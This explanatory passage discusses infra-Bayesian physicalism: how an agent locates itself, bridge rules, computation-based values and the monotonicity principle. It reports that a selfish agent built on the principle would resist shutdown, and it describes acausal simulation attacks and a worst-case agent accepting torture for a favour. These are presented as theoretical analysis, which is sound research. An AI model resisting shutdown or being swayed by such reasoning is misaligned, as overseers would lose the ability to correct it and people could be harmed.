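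A Cartesian agent assumes that it exists, so a theory gets no credit for predicting the agent's existence. In IBP, a hypothesis may assign any probability to *G* being run, and that probability affects how much the hypothesis matters to the agent's choice.

A simplified example with ordinary probabilities shows the effect. The robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses, A and B. The universe runs *G* with probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. If the universe does not run *G*, the loss is 1. If it does, action *a* has a loss of 0 under A and 1 under B, and action *b* has the reverse.

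| Action | Loss under A | Loss under B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| *b* | 1 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.95 |

Action *a* lowers the expected loss by 0.45 from its maximum of 1, and action *b* lowers it by 0.05. The robot therefore acts as if Hypothesis A were nine times as likely as Hypothesis B. In general, if hypothesis *i* has prior weight *ζᵢ*, runs the agent with probability *pᵢ*, and gives policy *π* a loss of *ℓᵢ*(*π*) when it does, the expected loss is

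$$\sum_i \zeta_i\big[(1-p_i)+p_i\,\ell_i(\pi)\big]=1-\sum_i \zeta_i\,p_i\big(1-\ell_i(\pi)\big)$$

so each hypothesis influences the choice in proportion to *ζᵢpᵢ*.

In the example, this does not depend on treating non-existence as the worst outcome. If the loss without a robot were 0, action *a* would have an expected loss of 0.05 and action *b* would have 0.45. The difference would still be 0.4, because the robot's action cannot affect a universe in which nothing runs *G*. The size of the loss without a robot would matter only if the action changed the probability that *G* runs.

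Ordinary learning works in the same way. The agent chooses a whole policy at the start and never revises its weights, but what it plans to do after a history matters only under hypotheses that run *G* on that history. With a single robot in the room, the robot's original regular hypothesis about the lamp has a weight of 2⁻¹² and is certain to run *G* on 001001. The original coin hypothesis has a weight of 2⁻⁸ and runs *G* on 001001 with probability 1/64, for a product of 2⁻¹⁴. If the stakes are equal, the regular hypothesis has four times as much influence on what the robot does next, the same ratio that Bayes's rule gives.

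*Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* defends a similar treatment of survival. It examines the argument that people who lived through the Cold War should think it was more dangerous than ordinary updating suggests, because nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. If no one has duplicates, survival is evidence like any other. Someone who starts with equal credence in survival chances of 0.9 and 0.1 should, after surviving, favour the first by nine to one.

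*Existence Is Not Evidence for Immortality*, a reply to the philosopher Michael Huemer, takes the stricter view that one's mere existence cannot count against a hypothesis that predicts observers and makes no reference to oneself. If Hypotheses A and B were both certain to produce some observers, though perhaps not our robot, the robot's existence would leave the odds even on this view. In IBP the odds would still be nine to one, because the agent considers one particular program rather than observers in general.

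### Comparison with the anthropic principles

IBP also differs from both standard rules for counting observers. In the earlier example, a fair coin decided whether a world contained one observer or ten, and each observer then saw a room number. The table gives the weight of the small world, which for IBP is that world's share of the total probability that the universe runs your program on your history.

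| Rule | On waking | After seeing room number 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 10/11 |
| Self-indication | 1/11 | 1/2 |
| IBP | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The ten observers have the same history when they wake up, so they count once. Each world also contains exactly one observer who sees the number 1. The result resembles the double halfers' answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, but it does not violate any updating rule, because the agent does not update. It also does not support the presumptuous philosopher when both theories imply with certainty that the philosopher's program runs on the same history.

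Numbers can still matter if the observers' histories differ by chance. Under the coin hypothesis, a single robot records 001001 with probability 1/64, or about 0.016. If there are ten robots, each with its own randomly lit lamp, the probability that at least one records this is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^{10}\approx 0.146$$

which is more than nine times as high. A hypothesis with enough robots is almost certain to run *G* on any short history, and by this measure alone it would do very well.

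Kosoy and Appel reply that such a hypothesis usually has little influence on the choice. If every history occurs somewhere, some robot will do well under almost any policy, so the policy hardly changes the loss of the best-off robot. They admit there are exceptions, such as a loss that depends only on the agent's actions, but consider these contrived.

This reply is less helpful if the universe is that large. Bostrom's two theories of the background radiation both imply that someone reads 2.7 kelvin and someone else reads 3.1. If *G* is almost certain to run on every possible history under both theories, the experienced histories are the same under both, and so is a selfish agent's loss from any given policy. Its measurement has no bearing on its choice, so it has no reason to favour the theory that astronomers accept. One could answer that the difference doesn't matter to such an agent,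 but this won't satisfy someone who wants to know the temperature.

An older proposal by the statistician Radford Neal has a similar difficulty. Neal avoids reference classes by treating the existence of someone with exactly one's own memories as evidence. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* judges that his method works well in small finite cases but runs into problems in a large enough multiverse.

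### Recovering the Cartesian agent

If an agent has a clean boundary between itself and its environment, IBP should give the same answers as the ordinary theory. Kosoy and Appel test this by translating a Cartesian hypothesis into IBP. The programs are *G* run on each possible history, so Γ is the set of policies. The physical states are the destinies. A Cartesian hypothesis *W* supplies a set of probability distributions over destinies for each policy. The translated hypothesis combines *W* with complete Knightian uncertainty about the policy.

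*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that for every policy *π* the physicalist loss then equals the Cartesian one:

$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi)=\max_{\mu\in W(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[L]$$

This result, Corollary 4.3, requires *W* to be causal, which means that only the actions the agent actually takes can affect what happens. It also requires the readings that *W* predicts from the agent's computer to be correct. Together, these conditions prevent the agent from using the computer to simulate itself on any history it hasn't already been through.

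The main step of the proof shows that the agent experiences only the beginnings of its actual destiny. Suppose the destiny is L1R. It is compatible with eight policies, and in the worst case α contains all of them. The record L0R departs from the destiny at an observation. Four of the eight policies go left after L0 and four go right, so α does not determine that action and L0R is not an experienced history. The record L1L departs at an action, and it is not experienced either, because all eight policies go right after L1. Only L and L1R remain. A longer record has fewer possible continuations, so its worst-case loss is no higher. The minimum in the selfish loss is therefore reached at L1R, and the agent's loss is exactly *L*(L1R).

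Corollary 4.5 extends this to an agent whose computer can run other programs. It requires the agent's beliefs about those programs to be independent of its policy, which Kosoy and Appel call no entanglement. A program that always returns the opposite of *G*'s answer would violate this condition. The bridge transform may leave open whether the universe runs the other programs, but a selfish loss does not depend on them, so the result is the same either way.

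The match fails when a predictor simulates the agent in a situation that did not occur. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the robot to give up some charge. On tails, it simulates how the robot would answer that request and helps the real robot only if the simulated one agrees.

| Policy | Loss on heads | Loss on tails | Cartesian expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
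| Refuse | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The Cartesian agent pays. But on tails the universe also runs *G* on the history in which the coin landed heads, so a selfish physicalist counts the simulated robot as a copy of itself. If the policy is to refuse, this copy has a loss of 0.1, while the real robot has a loss of 0.9. The physicalist uses the lower loss, so its expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. Its expected loss from paying is still 0.3, so it refuses and leaves the real robot without help.

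Kosoy and Appel think agents that are not selfish should be able to avoid the problem, and they suggest an argument that would cover some selfish agents too. Suppose the robots normally live on after answering, but the predictor switches its simulation off. The simulated history then gets its worst possible continuation, say a loss of 1. This makes the real robot the better-off copy on tails, so the expected loss of refusing goes back up to 0.5 and the agent pays. They had not yet worked this out in general.

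Even where the losses match, the two kinds of agent start from different priors. The translated hypothesis has to include the agent's source code, which makes it long, so a physicalist agent with complex code gives a low prior weight to being a Cartesian agent. Similarly, a Cartesian agent would need its own source code to state a physicalist hypothesis, so it would need a lot of data to learn one.

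### The failures blamed on bridges

Kosoy and Appel developed IBP to avoid the problems they attribute to bridge rules. A hypothesis in IBP describes the world without reference to the agent's observations, so it is not penalized for a long description of a camera. The robot also has no reason to seriously consider that it might be a clump of dust in outer space, because it looks for a place where the universe runs *G*, and dust does not run *G*. Kosoy and Appel do not estimate how many bits the robot saves overall.

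IBP's answer to the towel over the camera is more convincing. For a Cartesian learner, the hypothesis that new physics begins when every pixel goes black might need only 20 extra bits. An IBP hypothesis can't refer to pixels directly, so it would need a law of nature that changes when the universe runs *G* on a history of black pixels, and that law would have to contain a description of *G*. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this adds about as many bits as the agent's source code. If the code takes 10,000 bits, the hypothesis with the exception has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ relative to ordinary physics. The protection would be weaker for an agent with a very short program.

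IBP can also favor a theory for explaining where the agent came from, but only to a limited extent. In one of the earlier theories, a factory made robots like ours every day, and in the other, they appeared by accident once in a billion years. If the universe lasts a thousand years, the accident has only about a one-in-a-million chance of happening, so the factory theory has a million times as much influence. If the universe lasts a trillion years, *G* almost certainly runs at some point under both theories, and the advantage disappears. IBP will not satisfy someone who finds the factory a better explanation in both cases, because it ignores how often the robot appears.

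Acausal attacks remain possible because the attackers can simulate the robot step by step, which gives the simulated robot an instantiated history. Their universe may also have simpler laws than ours. But the attackers no longer benefit from a shorter bridge, so their remaining advantage is roughly the difference in length between the descriptions of the two universes, ℓ(*U*′) and ℓ(*U*). If the bridges accounted for 480 bits of a 500-bit difference, the odds in the attackers' favour would fall from 2⁵⁰⁰ to 2²⁰, or about a million to one.

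Odds of a million to one are still bad for the robot, but it may be able to defend itself against them. Kosoy and Appel have in mind a "consensus" algorithm, in which the agent acts only when all its reasonably plausible hypotheses agree. At odds of 2²⁰, far fewer hypotheses would need to agree than at 2⁵⁰⁰, so the agent could act more often. Kosoy also told Filan of a conjecture, not yet proved, that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree with one another because none of them privileges its own point of view. If so, an attack could not convince the robot that it was in a simulation while the people who built it had good reason to think otherwise.

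## The assumptions of infra-Bayesian physicalism and the objections to them

The robot can find itself by looking for *G* only if it knows what *G* is and there is a fact about which programs its world runs. Kosoy and Appel also assume that an agent's goals can refer only to programs and their outputs. A goal about lamps or diamonds therefore has to be restated as a goal about computations.

### Values that attach to computations

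A robot that wants as many paperclips as possible may discover that the best theory of its world describes quantum fields and has no term for paperclips. Its goal then refers to nothing in its own model, which researchers call an ontological crisis. The designer could require every hypothesis to include a function

$$\nu:\Phi\to\Phi_0$$

that translates physical states into a fixed vocabulary Φ₀ in which the goal is stated. Kosoy and Appel reject this because *ν* is a bridge rule for values and brings back the old problems. Once a hypothesis includes a definition of paperclips, it takes few extra bits to add that a constant of nature doubles when all the paperclips are red. This is the towel over the camera again. Attackers in a simple universe could also write a picture of our universe wherever a short *ν* would find it.

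A goal about computations still applies when the agent changes its hypothesis about physics, because Γ is the same under every hypothesis. On AXRP, Kosoy said that a physicalist who wants paperclips should pick a model of physics that contains paperclips, and then want the universe to run that model with many paperclips in it.

Kosoy and Appel work out a version for an agent that wants gliders in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. Each cell's state depends on a three-by-three block of cells one step earlier. The agent counts a piece of the grid's history as real if it includes all the earlier cells that its later cells depend on, and if the universe runs the rule on them with the results that the piece records. The agent gives each real piece the loss of its worst possible completion and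 takes the lowest of these values as its own loss. It makes no difference whether the grid is on a screen or in a computer that nobody looks at.

Kosoy and Appel expect the same method to work for diamonds, with a theory of physics in place of the grid's rule. The designer would have to choose the theory. A definition from chemistry and one from quantum mechanics might agree in our universe and disagree in others, and they think neither is the right one. They did not know what to do if the chosen theory involves chance.

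Suppose the robot defines diamonds by classical chemistry but lives in a world of quantum fields. It has to find out whether this world runs the chemistry program, and Kosoy and Appel allow that the world may not. If the program only approximates what the fields do, its outputs do not follow exactly from the fields' behavior, so the program may count as running only in part or not at all. The robot could then assign no value to a room full of diamonds. It no longer needs *ν*, but it still needs a hypothesis that connects the fields to the program in its goal.

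Many people will object to the assumption itself. Filan described a universe that obeys quantum mechanics and contains a simulation of a classical world, and another that obeys classical mechanics and contains a simulation of a quantum world. Kosoy agreed that a physicalist's loss function can't really assign them different losses. The agent also can't want chairs if the world is classical and sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy said one could find this objectionable, or liberating because it makes the difference between a thing and its simulation irrelevant. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the same view to existence, which it says depends only on whether the universe instantiates a certain computation, anywhere and in any way.

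A mathematician who studied the theory for three months under Kosoy's mentorship and reviewed it in 2023 was uncomfortable with what this implies about time. A computer could run the moments of a person's life a thousand years apart, or in the wrong order, and the physicalist would value them the same. The definition of an instantiated history allows this because it requires the universe to run *G* on every earlier step of a record, but not at an earlier time. The reviewer also thought that most people would reject the idea that everything valuable is a computation, which is a reason not to build that idea into a powerful machine.

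One could accept the search for *G* as a way to locate the robot and still deny that only computations matter. But the robot would then need another way to state its goals under every hypothesis, and the obvious candidate is *ν*.

### Does a stone run every program?

An older objection applies to any theory that relies on facts about which programs are running. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a program only means having states that one can match to the program's states, then almost any object runs almost any program.

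Suppose a stone cools through six slightly different temperatures in six ticks. If a dictionary translates the third and sixth temperatures as 1 and the other four as 0, the stone has "computed" 001001. A different dictionary could be written for any other six digits. If this counted as computation, the robot would find *G* in every stone, and the search would be useless.

The bridge transform does not accept such dictionaries. The stone would have cooled in the same way if the program had printed something else, so the program may not be running. One can also show this from the rule about more and less detailed descriptions. If *t* replaces each physical state with a different label, one can apply the rule to *t* and then to its inverse. Together the two results give

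$$(\mathrm{id}_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma}\times t)_*\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)=\mathrm{Br}\big((\mathrm{id}_\Gamma\times t)_*\,\Theta\big)$$

so relabelling the states changes nothing about which facts are manifest. A dictionary that gives several states the same label, like the one for the stone, only discards detail, and discarding detail never forces more programs to be running.

A dictionary that mentions the program's output is harder to exclude. One example uses the lamp that is stuck on dark, with dark standing for 0.

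| Output | Lamp | Lamp compared with the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | dark | match |
| 1 | dark | mismatch |

The program may not be running if a hypothesis uses "dark" and "lit" as its physical states, but it is certainly running if the hypothesis uses "match" and "mismatch", because the physical state then varies with the program's output. The definition of the transform allows the second choice, since a hypothesis may use any finite set as Φ.

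The simplicity prior counts against the second hypothesis, which has to specify the program in order to describe its physical states. A hypothesis that makes a stone run *G* in this way therefore has to include a description of *G*. A shorter hypothesis lets the physical state record the outputs of all programs at once, so that every program is running, including *G*. But every history occurs in such a universe, so this hypothesis usually has little influence on what the robot does.

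Evidence can also support a real link between a lamp and a program. Suppose the lamp flashes twenty binary digits, and the robot later works out that they match a certain program's outputs for the inputs 1 to 20. If the flashes were random, the probability of this match would be 2⁻²⁰. If it takes 12 more bits to specify that the lamp shows the program's outputs, the linked hypothesis is still favored by 2⁸, or 256 to one. A stone provides no such evidence, because one can write the dictionary that translates its states into the program's outputs only after seeing those outputs.

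The theory therefore avoids the usual form of the worry, but only by relying on a prior over hypotheses that Kosoy and Appel had not yet defined in detail. It also never establishes that the stone is *not* running the program. This is harmless in the original theory, because the agent prepares for the case in which the only programs running are those that must be.

### Knowing one's own program

Kosoy and Appel admit that the agent needs access to its own source code. They point out that modal decision theory, an earlier approach in which agents reason from proofs about programs, also required this.

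Quining shows that the assumption is at least consistent. A program cannot contain a plain copy of its whole text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Instead, the programmer stores the text of the program's instructions as data, and the instructions write out that data twice, once as it stands and once in quotation marks. The result is the complete program, instructions and data together. *G* can produce its own text this way and then reason about it instead of printing it.

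But the text is what the programmer wrote, and the hardware may run something else. Suppose a fault changes one bit in the robot's memory, and from then on it turns right where *G* would have turned left. The robot now runs a slightly different program. A selfish physicalist would count the fault as the end of its own record, as if the anvil had hit it, unless something else went on running *G*. This is better than AIXI, which has no hypothesis in which damage changes how it chooses its actions, but it seems too strict for small changes. A harmless software update would also count as the end of the record, unless *G* already treated updates as part of its input.

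If a robot's program is replaced by one that always gives the same outputs, whether the robot survives depends on what it knows. Under a hypothesis in which the two programs' outputs are certain to match, both programs count as running whenever either is. A robot that can prove the programs equivalent therefore survives the replacement, but one with Knightian uncertainty about whether their outputs match may not.

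Kosoy and Appel listed uncertainty about the source code as a topic for future work and later added a note that quining might make it unnecessary.

The robot also needs more than its code to recognise itself, because it takes responsibility only for instantiated histories. Kosoy gives an example in which the robot presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's two boxes. Omega has filled the closed box only if the robot would take that box alone whichever button it pressed. An agent that follows updateless decision theory takes only the closed box and gets the million. Suppose a physicalist robot intends to press A. A history in which it pressed B contains an action that *G* would not take, so the robot regards its behaviour there as outside its control. In the worst case the closed box is empty whatever the robot does, so it takes both boxes to get the $1,000 in the open one.

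### Is there a fact about what is running?

Kosoy and Appel raise the next objection themselves. IBP is supposed to describe the world without privileging any observer, but which facts are manifest seems to depend on the agent. A hypothesis is only what some agent believes, and if it treats a mathematical fact as certain, the transform makes that fact manifest in every physical state.

Their tentative answer is that the agent is part of the physical world too. If it learns that a program prints 0, its memory, which is part of the world, now contains a record of this. A second agent who knows that the first is a rational physicalist should then agree that the fact is manifest. They conclude only that manifest facts may be objective in some sense, and call for more formal work.

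Suppose two robots are in the room with the stuck lamp, and the first has worked out that the program prints 0. The second has not, but it knows that the first did the calculation and will roll left if the answer is 0 and right if it is 1. The second robot's hypothesis now includes a physical event that depends on the program's output so, regardless of the lamp, the robot agrees that the program is running.

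The answer fails if the first robot's belief is correct only by luck. Suppose its designer tossed a coin, wrote "the program prints 0" into the robot's starting beliefs, and happened to be right. The robot would hold this belief even if the program printed 1. For the first robot the fact is manifest everywhere, but the second robot finds nothing in the room that depends on it, so the two disagree. If the designer had calculated the program's output instead, the first robot's belief would depend on that output through the designer's calculation, and the robots would agree again.

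Kosoy conjectures, without proof, that physicalist agents would come to agree. The conjecture resembles Aumann's agreement theorem, which implies that two people with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. Kosoy told Filan that the theorem does not apply to Cartesian agents, because each one's prior is about its own observations and so they do not really share a prior. Two physicalist agents could share a prior, and even if their sensors had nothing in common, they could still discuss which programs are running and what those programs output.

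### Whether physics can be left out

One reader of the 2021 paper asked what the set Φ of physical states contributes and why the agent couldn't start with beliefs about Γ alone. The agent discards Φ after the transform, and neither its loss nor its rule for comparing policies refers to it.

Kosoy replied that Γ alone is not enough, because the loss and the counterfactuals also depend on α, the set of computational universes that physics leaves possible. But the agent might start with beliefs about *y* and α together. Kosoy conceded that this could be roughly equivalent to starting from physics, if each hypothesis stays the same under a further bridge transform.

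That condition excludes some hypotheses that look harmless. Suppose a single program prints one bit, and a hypothesis allows only these two cases:

| Output *y* | α |
|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1} |
| 1 | {1} |

In the first case, the hypothesis never combines an output of 1 with α = {0, 1}, so anyone who knew that α was {0, 1} could infer that the output was 0, even though the physical world supposedly leaves both outputs possible. The transform corrects this by changing α to {0}. A hypothesis that also allowed α = {0, 1} with an output of 1 would avoid the contradiction.

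So Φ may be removable, although Kosoy thought the transform was not. Φ provides a reason to favour some hypotheses over others. We expect the laws of physics to be short, but we don't have the same expectation for a list of which programs are running. A universe with simple laws might run a set of programs that would take a very long time to list, and an agent without Φ might give that universe too little weight. Kosoy left open whether the best prior would need Φ.

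Kosoy also denied that the purpose of Φ is to solve the ontological crisis. IBP handles the crisis by assuming that every agent's goals are correctly expressed in terms of programs and manifest facts. The argument for IBP's treatment of values therefore depends on computationalism, not on IBP's treatment of physics.

### Where the bridge went

A hypothesis in infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) has no part specifying which physical events correspond to the agent's observations. The agent has to get this information elsewhere, and some of it now comes from the designer.

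*G* takes a list of actions and observations drawn from two fixed sets that the designer chooses. Suppose we gave the robot an eight-pixel camera and a small routine that outputs 1 if any pixel is lit. Each observation has 2⁸ = 256 possible values if the routine is part of *G*, but only two if it is part of the room. The room runs both versions of *G*, and the physics doesn't determine which one is the robot. This is less harmful than a wrong bridge, because either version will locate itself correctly. But the theory doesn't determine the boundary between the robot and the room, so someone has to choose it. The defender of updateless decision theory in 2014 also left this question open.

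Kosoy and Appel do stipulate a link for the computer that the robot uses. They assume a relation *C* between destinies and computational universes, which rules out a history in which the computer gives 49 for 6 × 8. This relation is a bridge axiom in Bensinger's sense, except that it links observations to mathematics rather than to physical events. The agent does not learn it from evidence.

Kosoy and Appel also remark that when the theory for a selfish agent is written in Cartesian form, it has a peculiar prior that must refer to the agent's source code, and also to its loss function if some hypotheses predict several copies of the agent. Some of the information that was in the bridge has therefore moved into *G*.

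The move still changes the weights. Suppose the code takes 10,000 bits, and two theories of physics take 16,000 and 16,020 bits. In Cartesian form their lengths are 26,000 and 26,020, so the odds between them are 2²⁰ to one with or without the code. In general,

$$\frac{2^{-\ell(w_1)-\ell(G)}}{2^{-\ell(w_2)-\ell(G)}}=2^{\,\ell(w_2)-\ell(w_1)}$$

A bridge's length does not cancel in this way, because a translation from quantum fields to pixels differs in length from a translation from bright and dark cells to pixels.

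The length of the code for *G* does not cancel when a hypothesis that refers to *G* is compared with one that doesn't, which is why a Cartesian learner would need a lot of data to start reasoning like a physicalist. Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring description length relative to the agent's own code, so that referring to *G* would add almost nothing to a hypothesis's length. For selfish agents, the two ways of reasoning might then start with roughly equal prior weight.

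This comparison leaves out the part of *w* that describes how physics depends on the outputs of programs. The 2023 reviewer doubted that a hypothesis with such a part would be short. Kosoy's answer, as the reviewer reports it, is that any agent needs beliefs about computations it has not yet done, so the need for them is not specific to IBP. This seems right about the beliefs, but it doesn't address the link between programs and voltages, which a Cartesian hypothesis doesn't need.

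The link could still be shorter than a bridge. One rule about how circuits work might cover every program that any computer in the room runs, whereas a bridge covers one robot's camera and wheels. Kosoy and Appel do not write out such a rule for a realistic physics, so nobody can yet compare the lengths. If the rule exists, the robot uses a general account of computing machines instead of a description of its own hardware, and the designer supplies the rest as *G*.

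### Reviewers and readers

The 2023 reviewer found the questions behind IBP more interesting than those behind the rest of Kosoy's work, but had mixed feelings about the answers. The reviewer thought the theory was a promising attempt to explain how an observer inside a world can prefer simple worlds, but noted that it lacked proofs and suspected a hidden trick in the argument. The reviewer counted it in the theory's favour that the machinery built to locate the agent also gave an answer to the ontological crisis. The reviewer accepted that IBP avoids the known simulation attack on AIXI (Kosoy and Appel themselves claim only to have weakened it), but warned that few people had looked for other attacks.

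The reviewer judged IBP a failed framework because its agents cannot regard running any computation as worse than not running it. The reviewer advised newcomers to attempt their own theories before reading about IBP, and saw no strong reason for a theory of self-location to need infra-Bayesianism. The bridge transform fails with a single probability distribution, but a different definition might work.

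Another reader granted that the theory's answers were consistent enough to make it a plausible guess, but could not see how to use it to resolve the confusions that had made the problem seem hard. About a year after publication, Kosoy wrote that no new problems had turned up and that IBP was still the best guess about naturalized induction, though there had been little progress on its open questions. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later work to which Kosoy contributed ideas and mentorship, calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

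Many readers have offered no opinion because they could not follow the mathematics. The reviewer, who had a background in pure mathematics, struggled to calculate even the simplest examples, and reported Kosoy's estimate that three people fully understood the original infra-Bayesian posts. Physicalism adds more mathematics to what those posts contain. With two one-bit programs, there are 32 ways to pair a computational universe *y* with a set α that contains it, and with ten there are 2¹⁰³³. A contribution assigns a number to each combination of such a pair and a physical state, and a belief is a whole set of contributions. This difficulty is also a problem for the theory, because Kosoy and Appel defend the bridge transform mainly by its mathematical properties, which few outsiders can check.

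Several people have tried to make the work easier to read. adamShimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021) explains at length the original posts, which he found dense despite the writers' skill at conveying intuitions. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* introduces the motivation through small examples. The 2025 revision of IBP explains the basics again, informally and rigorously, for people who have not read the 2021 paper. Readers who asked for gentler material also learned that Appel was working on a textbook. Kosoy has looked for students too. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* lists a February 2025 call to gauge interest in a mentorship programme and a January 2026 call for applications to Kosoy's mentorship at PIBBSS, a research organisation.

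## The monotonicity principle and the 2025 attempt to remove it

The 2023 reviewer rejected infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) because of the monotonicity principle, which requires that running more computations never makes an outcome worse for the agent. On AXRP, Kosoy called it the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework. The principle follows from combining two other parts of the theory, though Kosoy and Appel did not set out to include it. The bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, and the agent prepares for the worst case.

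### Why the agent cannot act on a dislike

Suppose the robot's loss is 1 if the universe runs a certain program and 0 if not. A machine in the room is running the program, and the robot can switch the machine off for a penalty of 0.2. If the robot does nothing, its loss is 1. If it switches the machine off, the program may still be running somewhere else, perhaps on a scale too small for the robot's physics to describe. The worst case is then still a loss of 1, plus the penalty, so the robot has no reason to switch the machine off.

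The same thing happens with any loss function *L*. The loss depends on the computational universe *y* and on α, the set of computational universes that physics leaves possible, and the agent's beliefs always allow α to shrink as long as it still contains *y*. Let

$$L^{\max}(y,\alpha)=\max_{\beta\subseteq\alpha,\; y\in\beta} L(y,\beta)$$

be the highest loss that the agent could suffer if α shrank to some smaller set β. Proposition 3.1 of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows that *L* and *L*ᵐᵃˣ have the same worst-case expected value under any such belief.

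*L*ᵐᵃˣ is never below *L*, so its worst case can't be lower. To prove that it can't be higher either, take any contribution in the agent's belief and move the probability of each case to the β with the highest loss. The result is also in the agent's belief, and its expected loss under *L* is at least as high as the original's under *L*ᵐᵃˣ.

The agent therefore behaves as if its loss function were *L*ᵐᵃˣ, whatever loss function the designer writes. *L*ᵐᵃˣ never decreases as α grows, so the agent is never better off when physics settles less. Kosoy and Appel concluded that one might as well require *L* to have this property from the start.

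### A red room and a green room

Kosoy illustrated the principle for a reader who had asked for an explanation without symbols. A selfish agent with no memory can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. For each room there is a program that computes what the agent does after seeing it. Leaving aside programs that are only partly running, there are four possibilities. The universe may run neither program, only the red one, only the green one, or both. The principle requires

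$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{red})\ge L(\text{both}),\qquad L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{green})\ge L(\text{both})$$

So "neither" is always the worst case and "both" is always the best, but the agent can prefer either colour to the other.

Suppose a designer ignores these inequalities and writes a loss function for an agent that hates green rooms:

| The universe runs | Loss the designer wrote | Loss the agent acts on |
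|---|---|---|
| neither program | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| only the red-room program | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| only the green-room program | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| both programs | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each number in the last column is the highest of the designer's losses that could result if more programs were running than the agent knows about. The designer meant the agent to prefer not existing to seeing only a green room, but the agent treats them as equally bad. It also assigns a higher loss to a red room than the designer intended, because it can't rule out that the universe is also running it in a green room.

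The reader asked whether the principle sets a baseline to which the agent's values are then added. Kosoy replied that the principle is only an inequality and allows any loss function that satisfies it. One could build such a function by summing contributions from different programs. Kosoy and Appel had used the best-off copy for selfish agents because this seemed less extreme than a sum.

### No world is worse than nothing

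For a selfish agent, the principle makes death the worst possible outcome. The robot will never drop the anvil on itself if it has any better alternative, but it will also resist being switched off, however bad the life ahead of it. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. The principle also implies that creating another copy of the agent can never make the agent worse off, even if the copy suffers for its whole life.

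An unselfish agent has the same preferences on a larger scale. Its worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding a world causally separate from ours never makes things worse. Filan asked about two programs, one that amounts to a happy man living a pleasant life and one that amounts to an unfortunate person who wishes he did not exist. Kosoy confirmed that the agent can't consider the second program bad and prefer not to run it.

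The monotonicity principle conflicts with human preferences, since most people can imagine a world so full of suffering that it would be better if nothing existed. About a year after IBP's publication, Kosoy called this conflict the strongest objection to IBP and admitted that every known way to resolve it required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

In April 2023 a critic argued that worst-case reasoning leads towards the monotonicity principle even without the bridge transform. The critic imagined an agent that cares less than proportionally about additional copies of the same event. Someone offers to do a child a favour if the agent creates a person and tortures him for a hundred years. If the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the rest of the universe, in the worst case the same torture is already happening many times. One more instance adds almost nothing to the loss, so even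 a small favour can be enough to make the agent accept.

The argument depends on how much Knightian uncertainty the agent has. An agent whose hypotheses assign definite probabilities to torture elsewhere could refuse. But IBP makes the problem as severe as possible, because the original bridge transform always adds this uncertainty and because further copies of an identical experience don't count.

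### Four responses from 2021

Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility. They thought it most likely that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but that people are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors did not need to be, and people took many centuries to stop thinking of human minds as metaphysically special. On this view, accounting for human preferences requires a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe. Such a theory might add to each physical hypothesis a prediction about which of several copies "I" will experience.

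One reader offered an evolutionary story that fits this response. Natural selection had to make our ancestors strongly avoid some situations, and the resulting aversion to suffering can become so intense that a person prefers not to exist. The reader thought an ideal reasoner would not share this preference, but did not claim much confidence in the story.

Even if this explains where the preference comes from, it doesn't show that the preference is a mistake. Someone can prefer preventing a world of pure misery to creating it without believing that minds are metaphysically special. The proposed theory would also need a rule for which copy one will turn out to be, and IBP was attractive partly because it didn't need one.

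Another possibility was that the formalism was flawed. Kosoy and Appel considered an easy fix, which was to keep only the maximal contributions in the bridge transform, meaning those in which physics determines as little as possible. They did not adopt it because it would break the transform's compatibility with more detailed descriptions of the world, which they expected to harm the agent's ability to learn in some way.

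They also suggested that what looks like a preference for death might really be a belief about what follows it. Nobody has died before, so a reasonable prior leaves some probability that death is not the end. Suppose the robot gives a weight of 0.1 to hypotheses on which it continues after the anvil lands, with a loss of 0.2, and otherwise death has a loss of 1. Dropping the anvil then has an expected loss of

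$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0.2=0.92$$

and the robot would choose it over a life with a loss of 0.95. Similar reasoning applies to unselfish agents and the end of the world.

This reproduces the behaviour but gets the reasons wrong. If the robot became convinced that nothing follows death, it would have to start preferring the painful life. People who think some lives are worse than death do not usually change their minds when they stop believing in an afterlife.

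The last response was to accept the principle and its odd consequences as correct. Whichever response was right, Kosoy and Appel thought agents that obey the principle were still worth studying. They hoped that studying them would lead to a more general theory, or at least show what such a theory would have to achieve.

### How much harm the principle would do

The 2021 paper also considers what would happen if an AI were built on the principle. In its toy model, a user cares about the history of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, and the AI somehow learns the user's loss function. The AI then applies the rule for gliders in the Game of Life, so the loss depends on the best piece of history that the universe really runs.

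Kosoy and Appel expected the outcome to be close to the best one for the user in all probable scenarios. The AI would choose wrongly if its only options were the destruction of everything and something even worse, but they argued that something must already have gone terribly wrong for it to face that choice.

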